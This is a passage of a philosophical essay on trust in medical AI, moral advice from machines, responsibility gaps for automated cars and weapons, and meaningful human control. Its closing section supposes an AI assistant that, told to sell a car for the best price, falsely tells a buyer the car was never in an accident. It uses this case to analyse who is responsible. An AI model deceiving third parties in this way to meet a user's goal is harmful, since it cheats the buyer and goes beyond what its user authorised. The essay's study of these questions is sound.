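A more serious difficulty is that trust may not explain the developer's obligations, as it is meant to. In many hospitals, management would take the 700 scans off the radiologist's list. She would have no choice, so by Nickel's definition she would not trust the tool. Yet the developer would seem to owe her just as much as if she did. The obligation probably comes from offering a tool for a purpose that people's health depends on. Nickel could reply that the hospital's managers gave the authority on her behalf, but he would then need to say more about how institutions trust.

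Nickel has a better answer to the charge that talk of trust diverts responsibility. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) repeats the warning that people will hold AI responsible when it cannot be. Nickel answers that the number of people involved in making and running an AI system is more likely to cause confusion about who is responsible. On his account, saying that a doctor trusts the tool also directly raises the question of who invited her to trust it.

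Hatherley also worries that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something that cannot care about them. This worry does not depend on the meaning of "trust". Nickel expects doctors to take on more work as researchers and managers of care, but he admits that something valuable might still be lost. How much is lost probably depends on the task. Someone who has a screening scan rarely meets the radiologist, so she loses little personal trust if software clears the scan, but the man with chronic pain could lose a great deal.

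Philosophers have not settled the matter. Jakob Thrane Mainz argues against Hatherley that at least one existing theory of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. International experts took an approach similar to Nickel's in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, where they agreed on a minimal definition of trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. They added that hospitals should promote such trust only where it is well grounded.

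### The EU's seven requirements

Ryan and Hatherley were both responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. The group listed seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

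Hatherley called the pursuit of trustworthy AI a conceptual misunderstanding and suggested speaking of "reliable AI" instead. But "reliable" would cover only some of the listed requirements. A screening tool that found every cancer but leaked patients' records would be reliable, yet it would breach the privacy requirement. *Keep Trusting* defends the term "trustworthy AI" on similar grounds, as a way to capture the ethical aspects of how people design and use AI.

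Nickel's four questions overlap with the requirements. Transparency helps clinicians access the reasons for using a tool, oversight helps limit its authority, and accountability concerns the people responsible for it. The main difference is that the EU group's list applies to AI systems in general, while Nickel asks whether a particular clinician should let a particular tool answer a particular question. A tool could do well on all seven requirements as an aid for sorting scans and still be unfit to clear them. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* says that frameworks like the group's assessment list often seem too broad and complex to judge a single application. Nickel's questions are easier to use, but they leave out much that the group covers, such as the environment and the interests of people who are neither doctors nor patients.

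### Should anyone take moral advice from a machine?

Nickel's colleague Elizabeth O'Neill studies whether people should ever trust an AI system's moral judgments. In the TU/e interview *Evaluating whether AI systems are ethical*, she asks what a system would have to be like before its advice to go vegetarian would be worth considering. She uses a general AI as a thought experiment, but thinks the answers will help with existing systems that influence hiring, parole and government benefits. In her view, institutions have introduced many of these without adequately evaluating them.

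In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine a woman called Flora whose grandmother has cooked her a meat dish. Given Flora's own values, the best thing to do is to eat it, and an AI assistant tells her so. If she eats it only because of this advice, without seeing that it would show respect for her grandmother's efforts, she does the right thing without understanding why. Here they draw on Nickel's 2001 argument that acting morally requires a grasp of the relevant reasons. Flora would also be no better at deciding what to do the next time she was served such a meal.

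People sometimes defer to each other on moral questions, such as when the stakes are low or when someone else is likely to judge better. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable partly because we can hold the other person responsible for the advice. If Nickel's account of medical AI is extended to moral assistants, the developers could answer for the advice instead. But it would be hard to establish that they had failed, because Flora could not find out later that the advice was wrong, as she could with a missed cancer. The developers' own values will also influence the advice in ways she cannot detect, and O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever confirm that an assistant was serving her values and not someone else's.

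An assistant that helped Flora find reasons would avoid some of these problems. It might remind her that she has previously regretted ignoring the cook's feelings, and she could then decide for herself. Even so, she may have had a duty to think of her grandmother without a prompt. Many people also seem wary of such assistants. In four studies with 2,604 participants, the psychologist Everett and co-authors found that people were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. The studies measured people's attitudes, which could be mistaken.

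Choosing the screening tool's setting is partly a moral decision, so whoever chooses it also needs to understand their reasons. Someone at the hospital should be able to explain why the tool clears 700 scans and not 500.

Nickel considered a more modest use of AI in ethics in a 2024 commentary, arguing that it could help research ethics committees review their many study proposals by highlighting relevant passages and suggesting precedents and explanations. He thought committees would be wiser to help develop such tools than to adopt whatever became available. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reported that supporters hope language models will catch errors and omissions and leave people more time for difficult questions, while critics fear over-reliance and bias.

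Even software that only highlights passages can take decisions away from the committee. If it highlights five pages of a sixty-page proposal and busy reviewers read only those, it has in effect cleared the other fifty-five, much as the hospital's tool cleared its 700 scans. To keep its authority, a committee would have to read some proposals in full and check what the software did not highlight.

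## Who is responsible when a robot or an automated car does harm?

When the screening tool missed two cancers, the patients could at least complain to its developer and the hospital. Some philosophers fear that as machines learn and act with less guidance, they will do harm for which we cannot fairly blame anyone. They call such a case a responsibility gap.

Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we hold its designers responsible, or sometimes its owner or operator, because they control how it works. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* restates his point as a condition on blame, that people are culpable for a bad event only if they had some ability to predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can do things nobody programmed it to do, so its makers may have been unable to predict or control them.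 According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias thought we must either use such machines and accept that nobody will answer for some of what they do, or go without them.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises Sparrow's reasons for thinking that everyone escapes blame:

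- The programmers could not fully predict or control what the weapon would do.
- The commanding officer's orders did not fully determine what it did.
- The weapon acted for reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Nyholm points out that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who switches on a dangerous device, knowing that it behaves at random, is responsible for the damage even though he could not have predicted it. The argument therefore also depends on the machine being an agent in its own right, whose decisions come between the human's choice and the harm.

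A responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Royakkers examined the problem of many hands in a 2015 book with Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart. It can arise without a machine deciding anything. For example, a bridge might collapse because a designer underestimated the traffic, a builder used slightly weak steel and an inspector skipped a visit, though none of these mistakes alone would have brought it down. An inventor who built and used a learning robot alone could face a responsibility gap, but not a problem of many hands. Most AI systems have many makers and also behave unpredictably, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

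### The soldier behind the screen

Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued in 2010 that responsibility can weaken even when a human makes the decision. They wrote about the "cubicle warrior", who operates an armed drone from a desk far from the battlefield. In their view, the screens and software distance him from what he is doing and encourage him to dehumanise the enemy. To be responsible, a person must know what he is doing, but the operator knows only what the system shows him. If software filters the images, recommends a decision and leaves him seconds to make it, he also loses much of his control. They concluded that we could no longer reasonably hold him responsible.

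Distance does not always reduce knowledge. A drone operator may watch a house for hours without being under fire, and could know more about the people inside than a bomber pilot would. The argument is more convincing about speed and filtering, but even there it excuses only the operator, not whoever chose the interface and decided how long he would have to think. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* distinguishes cases where the law holds no one liable from cases where it holds the wrong party liable, who may be the nearest human operator. The cubicle warrior seems to be a case of the second kind.

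The argument probably applies to more weapons now than in 2010. In the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller writes that armed forces officially still keep humans "in the loop", but that AI reduces what those humans contribute, for instance by identifying targets, especially when speed is crucial. Royakkers and van Est also discussed non-military robots in *Just Ordinary Robots* (2016), a survey of the ethics of robotics. The person nominally in charge of an automated car may have even less time to act.

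### How should a car crash?

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) considered what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. In their example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers cannot take over in time, so the car's makers have to prepare it for such situations.

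Many writers had compared this with the trolley problem. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Nyholm and Smids, both then at Eindhoven, found three differences.

Programming automated cars for crashes differs from the trolley problem in who decides and when. The bystander in the trolley problem is alone and has to act at once on the few facts the philosopher gives her. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens can decide together how to program cars, long before any crash, and can consider whatever they think relevant. Philosophers who discuss trolleys also set aside moral and legal responsibility, whereas people who put cars on the road have to settle who will answer for crashes.

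The remaining difference is that the bystander knows exactly who will die, while the car can only estimate the truck's weight, the grip of the road and the chance that the pedestrian will jump aside. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian to save five passengers would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hitting the truck would give each of the five passengers a 20 per cent chance of dying, and that swerving would save them all. Staying in lane would then lead to one death on average, so a car programmed to minimise expected deaths would swerve even if this had a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. Many people would find that unacceptable but would accept swerving if the chance were 1 per cent. Somebody has to choose a threshold in between, and trolley cases do not help because they treat the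 deaths as certain.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argued that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how limited the car's information is, so perhaps the car should never swerve. The argument is plausible when the obstacle is a person on the road, but less so for the oncoming truck, which would keep moving even if the car stopped.

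Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defended the comparison, and Nyholm later softened his position. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), a chapter published after he left Eindhoven, he concluded that comparing crashes with trolley cases is at least indirectly useful, because working out the differences clarifies what matters. He also discusses the Moral Machine, a huge online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill. Its researchers found that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own cars to protect the passengers. If so, letting each owner choose would lead to cars that few people want others to drive. Nyholm and Smids opposed owner choice for a different reason, which was that cars with different settings would coordinate less well with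 each other.

Müller's view of trolley cases softened too. In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wrote that they seemed to offer nothing new to ethical theory or to the programming of cars. He thought speeding, risky overtaking and driving too close were more common ethical problems, and that traffic law already covered most of them. In 2026 he still doubted that a car would ever face a trolley problem, but said the relevance of such cases was debated.

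### Acting under supervision

If a car crashes, Nyholm asks what kind of agent it was. He describes several levels of agency. A simple robot that searches a room for objects and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. An agent that also follows rules has principled agency. If an authority watches over that agent and can stop it, its agency is supervised and deferential. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions, and either defend them or change them.

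An automated car pursues a destination and obeys traffic rules, and people can stop or update it, but it cannot discuss its reasons. In this respect it resembles a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. When she rakes leaves because a parent told her to, Nyholm calls it collaboration, even if she does most of the work, because the parent set the goal and supervises. He thinks an automated car is also collaborating with people, because it never chooses its own destination.

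He then imagines an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we blame the adult, who starts and directs the robbery. By the same reasoning, we should look for responsibility among the people who start, supervise and manage a machine's work. A military robot would leave a gap in responsibility if it appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere. Nyholm accepts that gaps could also arise if people lost control of a machine and could no longer stop it.

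Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that current AI has supervised agency but denies that people collaborate with it. Nyholm's conclusion may hold even without collaboration. The adult would be just as guilty if he had sent a trained dog into the bank, and few people would call the dog his partner. It seems enough that he started the robbery, directed it and could have called it off.

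### One crash, several people

In May 2016, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky. The man in the car died. According to Nyholm, Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible", and promised to improve the sensors.

Nyholm proposes five questions for such cases. Who was supervising the car? Who could start, take over or stop it? Whose preferences about driving style did it follow? Who was better placed to observe how it behaved on the road? Who understood, at least roughly, how it worked? He does not apply these questions to the Tesla crash, but the crash is a good test of them.

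The driver chose the trip, could have braked and was the only person watching the car, which supports Tesla's statement. However, it is hard to keep watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that once crashes are rare, it is unfair to expect users of automated cars to pay enough attention to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the driver had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and that the system's design had allowed this.

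Tesla's engineers had decided how the car would drive and could change it, and they understood its sensors far better than the driver did. Nyholm uses the crash as the model for a case in which the driver supervises the car and is responsible. He contrasts it with a case in which the makers monitor and update the car and are mainly responsible. But Tesla promised to improve the sensors, so the crash fits both cases. A company should not be able to make its customer the sole supervisor just by declaring that he is.

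The truck driver was not collaborating with the car or its makers, so the five questions do not cover him, although the safety board found that he had failed to give way. Lawmakers had allowed such cars on public roads, and Nyholm and Smids say that a society that does this must take responsibility for some of the consequences.

Several people contributed to the crash, so it does not seem to have left a responsibility gap. The difficulty is how to divide responsibility among them, which is closer to the problem of many hands. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) argues against Nyholm that worries about gaps are still justified when several people are involved without obviously collaborating. Nyholm had conceded part of this by leaving open who is more responsible, the owner who decides where a car goes or the company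 that decides how it gets there.

Google had reacted very differently three months earlier, when one of its test cars hit a bus in California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted that it bore some responsibility. This was easier for Google because it was running the test itself and had only a damaged car to account for.

### Does every harm need a culprit?

Nyholm denies most responsibility gaps because he thinks we can usually find responsible people. Others question whether such gaps exist at all. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Tigard (2021) thinks there is no gap once we are clear about the concepts involved. Königs (2022) is also sceptical, and asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad.

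When a robot or an automated car does harm, the victims may want someone to be punished. John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap". Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would make all users of automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This could compensate victims, but would probably not satisfy those who want punishment. Their desire does not prove that anyone did wrong, and a court that gave in to it might punish an operator simply for being nearest to the accident.

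Before Müller came to Eindhoven, he and Thomas Simpson proposed a different approach to autonomous weapons (Simpson and Müller 2016). They argued that we do not assume someone is responsible for every bad event, and that the real issue may be how a technology distributes risk. The encyclopedia adds, following Sven Ove Hansson, that we should identify who is exposed to the risk, who may benefit and who decides.

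These questions bring out a difference between the two cases that the search for a culprit can miss. The man in the Tesla had chosen to use the autopilot and benefited from it. Elaine Herzberg, whom an experimental Uber car killed in 2018 as she crossed a street in Arizona, was exposed to the risk of Uber's test without taking part in it. That exposure would have been a reason to object to the test even if nobody had been hurt. The approach still leaves room for responsibility, because whoever decides to expose pedestrians to a risk can be asked to justify it.

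Müller remains unconvinced that responsibility is the main problem with autonomous weapons. He wrote in 2020 that they might make it harder to identify and prosecute the people responsible, but that digital records could help, at least in conventional wars. He was more worried about criminals, other non-state groups and conflicts between very unequal sides. In 2026 he added that a total ban now seems "off the cards". Digital records can establish who launched a weapon and what it did, but they are less useful against Matthias's argument, since a complete record might only confirm that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

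Danaher also argues that machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important. He contrasts this with accepting the choice as one's own, which he calls responsibilisation. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends responsibilisation to a radiologist who defers to an opaque system and takes responsibility for the result. This may be admirable in a doctor, but a hospital that came to expect it could use her to shield the system's developer from responsibility.

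Danaher and Nyholm (2021) described a related problem, the achievement gap, in which a machine does so much of the work that people deserve little credit for a good result. A doctor who merely passes on a program's correct diagnosis, for example, has achieved less than one who worked it out herself.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio wants designers to prevent responsibility gaps before anything goes wrong. While at Delft, he and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed an account of meaningful human control with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it.

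The Tesla appears to have failed on both counts. A truck across the road is a reason to brake, and the car did not respond to it. The driver was nominally in control, but if he relied on the automation too much, he did not fully understand what it could do. Human control in this sense depends more on how well the car, the driver's knowledge and the company's instructions fit together than on whether someone has a hand on the wheel. Santoni de Sio was also rapporteur of the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of self-driving cars.

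He and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is really four separate gaps. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes one of these, the culpability gap, as a problem about whom we can justly blame or hold liable. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot understand or explain what a complex system did. A public accountability gap is the version of this problem that concerns public institutions. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who make or use a system are unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil them.

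The distinction explains why some of the disagreement above persists. Suppose a city's automated bus injures a cyclist. Insurance could pay for her treatment even if nobody could tell her why the bus turned. A full explanation might show that no individual was to blame, and the engineers might still believe that safety was someone else's job. Nyholm's questions mostly help with culpability, and digital records with accountability. Neither would make the engineers more careful unless the city also gave them clear duties.

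Santoni de Sio's inaugural lecture was about the step from responsibility to democracy. His *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024) likewise moves from the four gaps and meaningful human control to their social dimensions, and then to designing for democracy. There is good reason to take this step, because a car should respond to the relevant human reasons, and those differ from person to person. The passenger wants to arrive quickly, the pedestrian wants to cross safely and the manufacturer wants to sell cars. Philosophers can say which of these reasons seem weightier, but they have no special authority to decide for everyone who uses the road.

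### Assistants that act for a user

Most of this work is about machines that do one job, but Milano and Nyholm (2024) considered AI assistants that act on a person's behalf. The encyclopedia cites their point that such assistants face significant hurdles, because someone would have to clarify who is ethically and legally responsible for what the assistants do.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to sell her old car for as much as possible. While she is asleep, it falsely tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident. She did not ask it to lie, and its developer had never heard of her car. As with the automated car, the user chose the goal and the company largely determined the means, so under Nyholm's approach there are still people we can question. The developer should have foreseen that an assistant told to get the best price might lie, even if it could not have foreseen this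 particular lie.

However, supervision is harder to find in the assistant's case. The assistant is meant to work without its user watching, and the buyer may have paid by morning. An assistant that sells cars, answers letters and books flights also has no rulebook comparable to the traffic law that an automated car must follow.

Nyholm's distinction between supervised and responsible agents also becomes less clear. He counted cars as supervised agents because they cannot discuss the reasons for what they do. An assistant that uses language can defend its lie, accept criticism and promise to be honest next time. This should not be enough to make it responsible, since it may have learned to produce apologies without understanding or caring about what it did. But Nyholm would then need to say what understanding criticism involves beyond responding to it well. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility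 gaps?* mentions Christian List's more radical proposal that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. Unlike a company, however, the assistant has no funds of its own to compensate the buyer.

Meaningful human control gives more practical guidance. The woman's reasons presumably include not wanting to cheat anyone, so an assistant that responds only to the price is badly designed. The assistant could also ask for her approval before it makes a promise or states a fact about the car. That would work for a few messages, but if it asked her forty times a day, showed her only its own summaries and gave her only seconds to answer, her position would resemble the cubicle warrior's.
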